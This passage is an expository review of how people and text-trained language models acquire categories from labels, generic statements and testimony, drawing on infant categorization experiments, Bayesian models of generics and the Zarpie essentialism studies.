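# Language and testimony as a source of human categories for people and for models trained on text

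## What does it mean to get a category from language?

A category is a set of things that people treat as alike for some purpose: dogs, weeds, promises. A concept is whatever inside a learner, human or machine, lets it sort things into the category and reason about them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people acquire concepts, but for most of that time they focused on the learner and paid little attention to what other people supply. Gelman (2009), in *Learning from Others*, described a shift in emphasis toward what other people supply, since much of what children know comes from others rather than from their own experience.

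Language models have since drawn a second group of researchers to the subject. These models, which include ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text written by people. They use the word "dog" competently, and the simplest of them have received only text. Anyone who relies on a model's words to mean what they usually mean has reason to care whether the model took the category of dogs from people's sentences or came to it in some other way.

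A learner can form a category by observation, noticing that several animals have fur and a tail and bark, and grouping them together. Or somebody can tell the learner which things belong together. Most people do both at once, as when a toddler sees a dog and hears the word "dog" at the same time. The distinction still matters because the two routes can produce different categories, and observation alone may never produce some of the categories that people use every day.

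### Dog, weed, promise

Dogs resemble one another regardless of who observes them. They share a body plan, a diet and a line of descent. These properties occur together, so someone who learns a new fact about a few dogs can reasonably expect it to be true of the rest. Philosophers call such a grouping a natural kind. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts it with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. These have nothing else in common, so people can't infer anything further from the grouping, and languages seldom have a word for it.

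A learner without language would probably still form a category of dogs, or something close to it. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, tested infants aged three and four months, who do not yet understand words. Infants tend to look longer at something new, so an experimenter shows the infant photographs of cats, for example, and then a new cat beside another animal. If the infant looks longer at the other animal, it has presumably formed a category that excludes that animal. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* reports that infants of this age can even tell cats from dogs by silhouette, using the outline of the head rather than the body. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, report visual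 categories in two-month-olds, in a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise things by sight.

The infants' category is not quite the adult one, though. Infants who had seen only cats treated a dog as outside the category, but those who had seen only dogs treated a cat as part of it. *Asymmetric interference in 3 to 4 month olds sequential category learning* describes this result and attributes such early categories to simple associative learning, in which a system picks up features that tend to occur together. A three-month-old's "dog" is therefore closer to "dog or cat". The category has to narrow later, and an obvious way this could happen is through an adult saying "no, that's a cat".

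Nature does not always determine which grouping to use, even for living things. Gardeners call callas and cannas lilies, but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), the philosopher John Dupré holds that both ways of sorting pick out real similarities and that the choice between them depends on what one wants to know. If he is right, a learner could find a real regularity in the world and still not find the one that people have named.

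"Weed" depends more heavily on people, because a weed is a plant growing where somebody does not want it. Maize is a crop in its own field but a weed when it sprouts from last year's spilled seed in a field of soybeans. A learner that sorted plants by leaf, root and chemistry would always group the two together. The category "weed" is not natural, even though plants grow without anyone's help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, what matters is whether the grouping is natural, not whether the things in it are, so synthetic elements can form a natural kind and "footwear under $100" cannot.

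A learner could acquire the category "weed" without language. If it grew food itself, it would have the purpose that makes the category useful. It could also watch a gardener for a season and note which plants end up on the compost heap. The learner needs some way to find out what people want, and being told takes much less effort than a season of watching.

"Promise" is a harder case, because promises may not exist without human practice. Hume held that a promise is "not intelligible naturally, nor antecedent to human conventions", and that people who had never lived in society could not make one even if they could read each other's thoughts. Rawls compared promises to home runs, since hitting a ball over a fence counts as a home run only where people play baseball. Other philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Hobbes thought that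 one person could transfer a right to another by an act of will, without any convention, and Scanlon grounds the duty to keep a promise in the expectations the promiser deliberately creates.

Promising is still hard to learn by observation alone on these theories. On Scanlon's account, the promiser must know that the other person wants assurance, the other person must know that the promiser intends to give it, and each must know that the other knows. A learner would have to track these layers of knowledge, none of which is visible. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, cite evidence that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with tasks about other people's minds. They also note that people who lack number words find it hard to represent exact quantities even when everyone around them counts, so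 living among people who have a practice may not be enough to acquire its categories. Numbers differ from promises, but the comparison counts against the idea that an attentive bystander would pick up the category of promises without being told about it.

*Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning* makes the same distinction between "table" and "freedom". A child can group tables largely on her own because they look enough alike, though other people's words help refine the category. She needs others much more to learn "freedom", because its instances are so varied and hard to point at.

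A category that rests on convention can support predictions much as "dog" does, once the practice it depends on exists. "Married person" is such a category, and in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Such a category is therefore useful to a learner that gets it from other people.

### Labels, generics and testimony

Being told can take several forms. Suppose a traveller arrives in a country where daxes live. (There are no daxes. Psychologists use the word in experiments because nobody has met it before.)

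A guide points to an animal in a tree and tells a visitor, "This is a dax." Here "dax" is a label, a word that a speaker applies to an individual as a member of a category. The visitor learns from it that this animal belongs with certain others, but she still has to discover what they share.

Then he says, "Daxes bury their eggs." This is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many members it applies to. It allows exceptions, such as male and young daxes, which don't bury eggs. No percentage separates the generics people accept from those they reject, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show. People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about one tick in a hundred, and reject "humans are right-handed",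 which is true of more than nine people in ten. A generic also differs from a statement about one animal. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* illustrates the difference with "Dogs have four legs" and "Shadow has a soft coat".

Over dinner the guide adds, "A dax lived under our porch until the flood." The traveller never saw that dax and has only his word for it. Testimony is what others tell a learner, as opposed to what it observes for itself. Philosophers apply the word to spoken and written reports in any setting, not only in court, as the chapter *Testimony* notes. The term describes where a belief comes from, not the grammar of the sentence, so the guide's label and his generic are also testimony if the traveller takes his word for them. Much ordinary knowledge comes from testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history, science,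 politics and what we know about one another, and hardly anyone has checked for themselves that atoms exist. People even use words whose exact application they leave to better-informed speakers, which philosophers call deference.

A learner inherits a category by acquiring it from the language of people who already have it, rather than discovering it independently. Children plainly inherit the category "promise" and seem to inherit part of "dog".

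### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developers feed it passages from a huge collection of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the pieces of text that might come next. A procedure then compares this guess with what the writer put and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Lupyan and colleagues note that a model needs very little to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". It needs more to continue "She pulled up the dandelions before they could", because a good guess draws on what dandelions do and what gardeners think of them.

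In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples (such as sample document summaries), on people's ratings of its answers, or on its success at tasks. Lupyan and colleagues describe the training on chosen examples as relatively small and say it works only because pretraining has already produced a capable model.

Pretraining mixes the two routes. The model groups things by regularities, much as the infants did, but it finds those regularities in sentences written by people who had already sorted things into categories. Whatever it learns about dogs is therefore testimony. This is roughly why Lupyan and colleagues expect a model to pick up human categories in learning to predict text well.

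A model that learns only from text is an idealisation. The leading models of 2026 also take in images, so they might learn to recognise dogs partly as infants do. Their developers also train them by reinforcement, in which the model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement could favour a grouping that no human language has a word for, if it helps with the task. Results about text-only learners therefore need some care when applied to current systems.

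### Four levels of inheritance

"The model has the category *weed*" could mean several things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. It helps to distinguish four levels: application, structure, causal knowledge and reliance.

Application means using the word as people do. A researcher can test it by describing plants in their settings, asking the model which are weeds, and comparing its answers with people's. The cases have to include maize growing among soybeans, because a learner that had merely memorised a list of weeds (dandelion, thistle, bindweed) would do well on ordinary examples but fail on this one.

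Even a good score on hard cases doesn't show what the learner's category consists of. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and every scene that fits one of these fits the others. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) pairs this example with an image classifier that labeled wolf photographs correctly but had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background.

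The structure of a category includes which members people find alike (similarity), which they consider good examples (typicality), and how far they extend a new fact from some members to others (inference). To compare structure, researchers can ask people and the model to rate thirty plants as examples of a weed. They can then tell both that a new fungus attacks dandelions and thistles, and ask which other plants it is likely to attack. If the model's answers correlate with people's, its category has a structure something like the human one.

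Rating all thirty plants correctly still does not show that the model understands why weeds share the properties they do. Many weeds sprout fast, produce a lot of seed and grow back from a scrap of root. Gardeners unintentionally select for these traits, because digging kills slower plants and spares the ones that recover. Causal knowledge is knowledge of what produces the shared properties, and a good way to test for it is to ask what would happen if something changed. If nobody digs a bed for ten years, the mix of plants in it will change. If the gardener starts selling dandelion leaves as salad, the dandelions stop being weeds but their roots stay the same. Someone who had learned only which plants go together could give perfect ratings and still confuse these two outcomes.

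Reliance means that the model uses the category in its own reasoning and goals. A student can pass an exam on weeds and still not use the category when gardening. Researchers can test for reliance by giving a model control of a gardening robot and an instruction that avoids the word "weed", such as "get this bed ready for the carrots to grow". If the robot removes every plant outside the rows, the model may be identifying weeds or only checking each plant's position. What the robot does with a carrot seedling outside the rows, or a thistle within one, shows which grouping the plan depends on. Researchers can also alter the model's internal representation of weeds and see whether the plan changes. Such tests are important because, as Rane and colleagues point out, a model's internal representations may be arranged much like people's without the model using them in a human-like way.

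With people, it is usually safe to treat the levels as one. Marina Bedny, in a dissenting note to the glossary *What we mean when we say semantic*, points out that even young children think of dogs as things that come from other dogs and that eat, breathe and grow, not just as things with fur and tails. A child who uses the word "dog" correctly very likely understands all this, or soon will, and adults are used to inferring the understanding from the usage. They base that inference on long experience with children, whose bodies and lives are much like their own. A language model has no such body or life, so each level needs its own evidence.

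The word does not always come before the category either. The infants in the cat and dog experiments had a category with some structure but no word for it, and a weeding machine that steers by camera could distinguish crops from weeds well enough for its task without any language.

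## Does hearing a shared name make people group things together?

Infants group cats together before they know the word "cat", so names can't be the source of every category. Names could still change which groups a learner forms, or how fast. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested this by showing infants a series of objects, calling each object by the same made-up name, and checking whether the infants then treat the objects as a category.

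As in the cat and dog experiments, an infant who has grouped a series of pigs should look longer at a cow than at a new pig. *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* describes an early experiment of this kind by Balaban and Waxman. Nine-month-olds who heard a name with the drawings preferred the animal from the new category more strongly than those who heard a tone.

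### Words, tones and silence

Althaus and Mareschal (2014), in *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, describe an influential experiment that Waxman and Markow published in 1995. Infants of 12 to 13 months saw a set of toys from one category and heard either "Look, an avi!" or "Look what's here!" When the category was narrow, such as cows, both groups later preferred a toy from outside it, such as a dinosaur. When the category was broad, such as animals as opposed to vehicles, its members looked less alike, and only the infants who had heard the name reliably preferred an outsider. Waxman and Markow called names "invitations to form categories".

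Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2010), in *Categorization in 3- and 4-Month-Old Infants*, looked for the effect in 46 much younger infants. Each infant saw eight pictures from one category, such as dinosaurs, and heard either "Look at the toma! Do you see the toma?" or a sequence of tones. The infant then saw a new dinosaur beside a fish. According to Medical Xpress' *Talk to your babies* (2010), only the infants who had heard words showed signs of having formed a category.

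Infants that young are very unlikely to know that "toma" is a name. Calls of nonhuman primates also helped them form categories, but by six months only speech did, so infants may respond to a broad range of sounds at first and only to language later. The effect may also be fragile at the youngest ages. In an unpublished student poster, *The Language Advantage*, Deneault reported that six-month-olds formed categories but found no sign that four-month-olds did.

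None of these comparisons included a silent condition. Althaus and Westermann (2015) point out that three-month-old infants can form categories in silence. The names may therefore not have helped the infants who heard them, and the tones may instead have distracted the others.

Robinson and Sloutsky found evidence that sound can interfere with how infants group things. They showed 12-month-olds a series of cats, and the infants later showed a greater preference for a bear only if they had seen the cats in silence. Infants who heard names or unfamiliar noises did not show this greater preference. On this interference account, sound takes up some of an infant's limited attention, so she takes in less of the picture. Unfamiliar sounds interfere more than familiar ones, which would explain why infants do worse with tones than with words.

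The idea that unfamiliar sounds interfere more than familiar ones would not explain the effect of primate calls, since few three-month-olds have heard such calls before. It also doesn't fit Waxman and Markow's result. Infants who heard "Avi" did better than those who heard "Look what's here!", even though "Avi" was the unfamiliar word and should have interfered more.

### One name or two

Plunkett, Hu and Cohen (2008), in *Labels can override perceptual categories in early infancy*, thought that names might well help infants form categories but that the existing experiments had not shown it. They gave ten-month-olds a set of cartoon drawings of made-up animals. Infants who saw the drawings in silence divided them into two categories. Then the researchers changed only the names:

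- With two names that matched the two visible groups, infants formed the same two categories as in silence.
- With one name for every drawing, they formed a single broad category.
- With two names scattered at random over the drawings, they formed no categories.

This is better evidence than a comparison of words with tones, because the silent condition shows what infants do unaided. Interference can't explain the differences between the naming conditions, because infants heard names in all of them and grouped the same drawings differently in each. The single name led them to merge two groups they would otherwise have kept apart.

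Different names can also lead people to separate things. Switzer and Graham (2017), in *14- to 16-Month-Olds Attend to Distinct Labels in an Inductive Reasoning Task*, describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds saw creatures that varied gradually from one form to another. Infants who heard one noun for all of them formed one category, while those who heard a different noun at each end formed two. But a name has to be consistent to help infants form a category. Waxman and Braun, in *Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories*, found that giving each object its own name did not help 12-month-olds.

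### What the name changes

Waxman and Markow suspected that a shared name leads infants to look for what the objects have in common. Althaus and Mareschal tested this by tracking infants' eyes as they looked at pictures of made-up objects. Each object had a fluffy ball that hardly varied from one object to the next, and a claw and a shell that varied more. At 12 months, infants formed the category whether they heard "Look at the Timbo!" or "Look at this!" Eight-month-olds did not form it in either case. But only the infants who heard the name came to look quickly at the ball. They did so at the start of a picture, before the name had played again, so the habit must have carried over from earlier pictures.

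In *Categorization in infancy*, Althaus and Plunkett (2015) tested 58 infants aged about 12 months with simpler objects. Each had a leaf that was nearly the same every time and a shell that varied a lot. Half the infants heard "timbo" with each of eight pictures, and half heard no name. In the tests, both groups spent 60 to 65 per cent of their time looking at the object that didn't belong, so they had formed the category with or without the name.

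The two groups had learned the category slightly differently. When the outsider had an odd shell, 21 of 29 infants in the named group looked at it first, compared with 7 of 27 in the silent group. Among infants who had heard the name, success in the tests was also associated with relatively more attention to the leaf. In the silent group, looking depended only on how much each part varied.

The evidence for a shift of attention is mixed. Both groups spent about a third of their time on the leaf, and Althaus and Plunkett did not find the quick early glance that Althaus and Mareschal had reported. They attribute the difference between the studies to how similar the parts of their objects were.

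Outside the laboratory, children hear names for only some of the dogs they see. *Sparse labels, no problems* describes a 2019 experiment in which LaTourrette and Waxman showed two-year-olds six examples of a new category. The children learned the category if they heard a name for all six examples and failed if they heard none. Children who heard the name for only the first two did as well as those who heard it for all six, but children who heard it for only the last two failed.

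Both of those groups heard the name twice, so the number of named examples can't explain the difference. Hearing the name at the start apparently gives the child something to add the unnamed examples to, while hearing it at the end would require her to go back over four objects she had seen no reason to connect. If the experiment carries over to ordinary life, a parent who says "dog" twice at the start of a walk may teach more than one who says it twice on the way home.

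### Adults and redundant names

Adults know thousands of names and can follow instructions, so researchers can test whether a name speeds up learning when it adds no information. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland did this in 2007 with drawings of two kinds of aliens, 16 in all. One kind had a flatter base and a slight ridge on the head, and the other had a rounder base and a smooth head. People had to work out which aliens to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, they heard a bell if they were right and a buzz if they were wrong. Some of them then saw the word "leebish" or "grecious".

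The word was redundant because the bell or buzz had already revealed the correct answer. But Lupyan and his co-authors reported that people learned faster with the names than without them. In a second experiment, names also helped more than a cue about where each kind of alien lived.

That result has not held up well. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, repeated the second experiment online with the same aliens and 76 adults. She found no overall advantage for people who got names (p = 0.30) and no sign that they learned faster. People who heard the names did score about 8.5 percentage points higher than people who read them.

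Her statistics treat one person's nine scores as if they came from nine people, which makes a difference between groups look more reliable than it is and a difference in the speed of learning harder to detect. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) also reports a failure to replicate the faster learning, and FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. The two reports share an author and a design, so they shouldn't count as independent failures.

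Names may help with learning some categories and not others. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computer model in which a name leads the learner to expect a particular sort of category. The name speeds up learning if the category is of that sort and slows it down otherwise.

A name for a feature may matter as well as a name for the whole category. Zettersten and Lupyan reported in 2020 that adults learned new categories faster and more accurately when the relevant colours or shapes were easy to name in English. Someone who suspects that "it's the red ones" can remember the idea and check it against the next example, which is harder with a shade she has no word for. The advantage in these experiments came from words people already knew, not from anything the experimenter called the objects.

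### Names and hidden properties

People group things partly to predict what they haven't seen. In 1986 Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman published an experiment on whether young children make such predictions by name or by appearance. For example, they showed four-year-olds a flamingo, which they called a bird, and a bat, which they called a bat, and gave a different fact about each. Then they showed a blackbird that looked much more like the bat and called it a bird. When asked which fact was true of the blackbird, the children mostly chose the flamingo's, following the name rather than the appearance.

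Infants do something similar before they can say much. In *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, Graham, Keates and colleagues (2013) tested 36 infants with toys that squeaked, rang or rattled. An experimenter squeezed a toy to make it squeak, called it a "blick", and then handed over another toy that she had secretly disabled. An infant who expects a toy to squeak will keep squeezing it, so the researchers counted the squeezes. Infants expected the second toy to squeak if it was also called a "blick", even when it had a different shape. They squeezed it less if it had a different name, even when it had the same shape.

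Switzer and Graham added a comparison with no names, using 70 infants aged 14 to 16 months. When two toys looked alike, infants who had heard different names for them tried the second one less than infants who had heard no names. When the toys looked different, the names made no difference, presumably because infants expected little of the second toy anyway. Infants of 13 months seem to ignore different names and go by shape.

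### A marker of a kind, or one more feature?

Psychologists disagree about why a name has these effects. Graham and colleagues favour the view that a name marks what kind of thing an object is. On this view, children assume that objects of one kind share hidden properties, so they extend the squeak or the blackbird's habits to everything with the same name. Sloutsky and others hold that a name is just another feature, like a colour or a tail. On their account, a shared name makes two things more similar, and children extend properties to similar things.

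Made-up numbers can illustrate the feature account. Suppose a child compares animals on six visible features, and a blackbird and a flamingo match on two of them. Their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the child then learns names for the animals and gives a name as much weight as four visible features, the total weight rises from six to ten. The similarity becomes (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6 if the two animals share a name and 2/10 = 0.2 if their names differ.

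Suppose also that the blackbird matches the bat on four visible features. Without names, the blackbird is more similar to the bat (4/6 = 0.67) than to the flamingo. With names, its similarity to the bat falls to 4/10 = 0.4, below the 0.6 for the flamingo. The child will now extend the flamingo's properties to the blackbird, even though she only counts matches and has no notion of hidden kinds. The blackbird shares two more visible features with the bat than with the flamingo, so this happens whenever the name weighs more than two features.

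Gelman and Markman's result therefore can't settle the dispute, and neither can the result with the squeaking toys, because giving things different names also makes them less similar on the feature account. Researchers have also reproduced the results of Plunkett and colleagues with a neural network that treats names as features. Proponents of the kind account need cases in which a name has an effect that a feature would not.

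Their best examples concern which sounds and words affect how children group things. A tone that plays with every picture is a shared feature, but it doesn't help infants form a category. By 16 months, infants use a new word to predict hidden properties only if a live speaker says it as a noun in a naming phrase. They disregard the word if it is recorded, said on its own, or used as an adjective. Graham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which four-year-olds grouped two unlike objects when both were called by the same noun, but not when they were described with the same adjective or had the same sticker.

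The feature account can fit the data if children give nouns more weight than adjectives or stickers, but it doesn't explain why they would. The obvious explanation is that they have learned what nouns are for. The kind account has trouble explaining the effect in the youngest infants. A three-month-old who responds to the calls of nonhuman primates can't be relying on knowledge of nouns, so the effect may have different causes at three and 16 months.

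### Objects with nothing visible in common

Westermann and Mareschal (2014), in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, conclude that infants form categories by sight from two months at the latest and that names begin to shape these categories towards the end of the first year. The infant experiments on grouping are consistent with this. The objects, such as pigs, looked somewhat alike, and infants often grouped them even in silence, though names changed the boundaries of the groups. These experiments leave open whether a name can create a category out of things that don't look alike at all.

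Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024) tested this with nine-month-olds in *The nature of label-induced categories*. They used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, because the looking test doesn't work when a new member of such a category has no visible sign of belonging. The alpha rhythm, one of the rhythms in this activity, weakens more when something rare appears.

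Participants saw pictures of four objects, each equally often. Three belonged to one category and the fourth to another, so the fourth object's category appeared only a quarter of the time. A stronger response to the fourth object means the person has sorted the four into two groups. The researchers first checked the method by showing 30 adults pictures of a fork, a knife, a spoon and a hammer, and the hammer produced the stronger response.

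Because a hammer also looks different from cutlery, the researchers next used six unfamiliar objects, split into two groups with no visible feature uniting either one. They called three objects "tacok" and three "bitye", and changed which objects were grouped together from one participant to the next. Fifteen adults learned the names and then showed the stronger response to the rare category. An experimenter showed infants the real objects one at a time, for a minute each, and named each at least four times. The infants then saw the pictures in silence. The response appeared on the left side of the scalp in 12 of 14 infants, though the statistics were borderline. It was clearer in a second group, where it appeared in 18 of 20. The researchers excluded another 30 infants, mostly for fussing or giving too little usable data.

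These infants formed groups even though there were no visible similarities to find, so names must do more than draw attention to such similarities or interfere with looking. The feature account can still explain this. Two objects that match on none of six features have a similarity of zero, but a shared name with the weight of four features raises it to 4/10.

But the pictures appeared without names, so an infant would have to recall the name when she saw the object. Pomiechowska and colleagues note that infants seem to do this unprompted only from about 18 months, though there is some indirect evidence at 12 months. They propose that a new word prompts an infant to create a mental marker for a category and store what she learns about its members under it, even if she later forgets the word. They also allow that hearing one name with three objects may have made her representations of those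 objects more alike, an explanation close to the feature account.

Another possibility is that the infants grouped the objects by when they appeared. The experimenter always showed the three objects with one name in a row and then the three with the other, and neither group of infants had a comparison group that saw the same sequence without names. The adults saw their objects in random order, so timing can't explain their result, but they had practised until they could name every object without a mistake.

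## What does a sentence such as "birds fly" teach that examples do not?

A shared name can lead a learner to group things together, but she still has to find out what the members are like. A generic sentence such as "birds fly" gives her some of that information. If she believes it, she knows something about birds she has never seen. It is hard to say exactly what she knows, though, because the sentence doesn't specify how many birds fly, and it is true even though penguins don't.

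### Weak evidence and strong conclusions

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied this in 2010 with invented animals called lorches. Adults took "Lorches have purple feathers" to mean that roughly 95% of lorches have them. But adults also accepted the sentence as true when far fewer lorches had purple feathers, even as few as 10%. They were more willing to accept such a sentence if the property was dangerous or distinctive.

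Because of this gap, a belief can become stronger as it passes from one person to the next. A speaker who knows that one lorch in ten has purple feathers can sincerely say that lorches have purple feathers, and her listener may conclude that nearly all of them do. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) give a political example in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*. People who learn that 25% of Democrats support affirmative action will reject "most Democrats support affirmative action", but they accept "Democrats support affirmative action" if they also know that only 5% of Republicans do.

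The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics don't depend on a percentage the way "most" does. She thinks they express a basic way of generalising that children have from the start. Usually almost all members must have the property, as with "barns are red". Far fewer are enough if the property is striking, such as carrying a deadly virus, or if it is the sort of property that characterises a kind, such as how an animal moves. But the exceptions must not have a rival property instead. Male robins don't lay eggs, but they have no other way of reproducing, so "robins lay eggs" is true. "Robins are female" is false because male robins have a rival property, being male.

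### A threshold that nobody states

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, try to do without these special conditions. "Some dogs bark" is true if the prevalence of barking among dogs is above zero, and "most dogs bark" is true if it is above one half. They propose that "dogs bark" is also true if the prevalence is above a threshold, but one that the sentence doesn't specify. "Tall" works similarly, since a height that is tall for a person isn't tall for a building.

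Call the prevalence p and the threshold θ. Before the listener hears the generic, she has some idea of how likely each prevalence is, which she gets from knowing how common the property is in other kinds. This is her prior, P(p). She doesn't know θ, so she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If p is 0.9, the sentence is true for 90% of the possible thresholds, and if p is 0.2, it is true for only 20% of them. The probability that the sentence is true at a given prevalence is therefore p itself, and Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

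P(p | generic) = p × P(p) / E[p]

E[p] is the average prevalence she expected beforehand, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. High prevalences become more likely, low ones less likely, and zero impossible.

Suppose first that she knows nothing about the property and thinks every prevalence p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her expected prevalence is 0.5. After she hears the generic, the probability density at each p is 2p, and her expected prevalence rises to the integral of 2p² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, or about 0.67.

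Now suppose that a kind either lacks the property completely or nearly always has it. She thinks there is a 70% chance that no lorch has purple feathers and a 30% chance that 90% do, so she expects 27% of lorches to have them (0.3 × 0.9). The generic rules out the first possibility, which raises her expectation to 90%. The sentence means the same in both cases, but she learns much more from it in the second because of what she already believed about feathers. This would explain why adults gave such a high figure for lorches, since the birds of a species mostly share a colour.

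The same arithmetic shows why exceptions weaken belief in a generic so little. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* mentions that children who learn that elephants are social animals can go on believing it after they meet Rowan, an elephant who isn't. Suppose our listener now sees a lorch without purple feathers. If she started with the all-or-nothing prior, she already expected one lorch in ten to be like this, so she doesn't change her mind. If she started with no idea about the property, the exception takes her expectation from 0.67 back to 0.5. Belief in a generic should therefore survive exceptions best where people already expect the members of a kind to be alike.

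The model also covers the decision to speak. The speaker knows the prevalence and compares two outcomes: what the listener would believe after hearing the generic, and what she would believe if the speaker said nothing. According to the formula, the generic multiplies the probability that the listener gives to the true prevalence by p / E[p]. Speaking therefore helps if the prevalence is higher than she would have expected, however low it is. The averages in this table are invented for illustration:

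| Sentence | Prevalence in this kind | Average across animals | p / E[p] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Robins are female | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Sharks don't eat people | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |

"Robins lay eggs" is worth saying because many animals lay no eggs. "Robins are female" tells the listener nothing she didn't expect, so the speaker in the model has no preference between saying it and staying silent. People rate that sentence as somewhere between true and false. "Sharks don't eat people" sounds odd, even though it applies to nearly every shark, because sharks are more likely than other animals to eat people.

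Tessler and Goodman compared the model's predictions with people's judgements of generics about categories, habits ("John runs") and causes, and report a very close match. Simpler models did worse. Prevalence in the model is the share of a category that people expect to have a property, rather than the share counted so far. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, people would still reject "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", because they would give the next justice only a 50% chance of having one. Ideas about what causes a property therefore matter in this model too, but only by changing the prevalence people expect. Much of Leslie's account is compatible with this, since the striking and characteristic properties she describes could also work by changing expectations.

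Under the formula, hearing a generic changes a listener's beliefs about prevalence exactly as seeing one example would, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that generics teach something special. A randomly chosen lorch has purple feathers with probability p, so a listener who saw one purple lorch would multiply her prior by p, just as she does when she hears the generic. Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, describe the model as mathematically equivalent to learning from a single example given by a teacher. If prevalence were all that a generic conveyed, "birds fly" would therefore teach no more than a teacher's single example of a flying bird. Being told is still useful when examples are hard to find, or when learning from them is dangerous, as with poisonous plants.

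### The Zarpies

Experiments with an invented group of people suggest that generics do convey something more. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek published the first of these in 2012. They used a picture book about people called Zarpies, with a different Zarpie and a different oddity on each of its 16 pages. One Zarpie was eating flowers, for example. Everyone saw the same pictures, but the wording came in three versions:

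- "Zarpies love to eat flowers."
- "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers."
- "This one loves to eat flowers."

The psychologists wanted to know whether the wording would affect essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and causes their visible properties. Essentialism describes how people think, and the belief may well be false. *childhood essentialism* (2025) gives the example of treating the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable when it is a social arrangement with a long history.

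Researchers measure essentialism with several kinds of question. They may ask whether a baby born to a Zarpie but raised by somebody else will still love eating flowers, whether a Zarpie could prefer crackers, or how many other Zarpies share one Zarpie's quirk.

People who had heard the generics gave more essentialist answers than either of the other groups. They were more likely to think that Zarpies are born loving flowers, that many Zarpies love them, and that a Zarpie can't be otherwise, although nobody had told them any of this. The people who heard "this Zarpie" also heard the name on every page, so the name alone can't explain the difference. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the effect appears in children and adults and lasts at least several days, with the first signs at about two and a half to three years of age.

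In 2021, Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes repeated the comparison of generic and specific wording in an online study of 204 children. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Again, children who heard generics gave more essentialist answers. The finding therefore looks solid, though two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study.

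The 2012 paper also tested the reverse effect, from belief to language. The researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of people, then had them talk about Zarpies with their children. These parents used more generics than the others did. Since hearing generics leads children to see a group in essentialist terms, parents could pass this view of a category from one generation to the next without ever stating it.

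Recordings of real conversations fit this account. Parents who use a larger share of generics when they talk about gender have children with more essentialist views of gender. This holds even for generics that contradict a stereotype, such as "girls play football". How often parents mention gender at all makes no difference. These are correlations, and parents who talk in generics may also pass on their views in other ways, such as through the toys they buy. The Zarpie experiments are better evidence of cause, but they use a group that children have no other way of learning about.

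Generics make up only a small part of what children hear. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* cites earlier research that found they were 4.7% of what was said while parents and toddlers shared picture books, and a smaller share during toy play. But two-year-olds already respond differently to "Do birds fly?" and "Do the birds fly?", and by 30 months children use the difference to draw conclusions about a new kind. Generics also occur in the text that language models learn from.

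More exact statements don't seem to be a practical substitute for generics such as "birds fly". Parents seldom say "most" or "many" when they talk to young children about kinds, and children understand these words later than they understand generics. Children and adults also tend to remember "most spiders shed their skin" as "spiders shed their skin".

### Why the wording matters

The listener saw the same Zarpie eating a flower whichever sentence she heard, so the extra information must come from the speaker's wording. A speaker who sees one Zarpie eating one flower and says "Zarpies love to eat flowers" evidently thinks that eating flowers has something to do with being a Zarpie.

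Zhang, Leslie and colleagues model this idea in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*. Some categories of people support generalisation better than others. If you learn a fact about one rock climber, you may well expect it to be true of others, but you would hardly generalise from one pedestrian to other pedestrians. In the model, each property either goes with the category or doesn't, and a category's coherence is the probability that any given property does. A generic is true if the property it mentions goes with the category.

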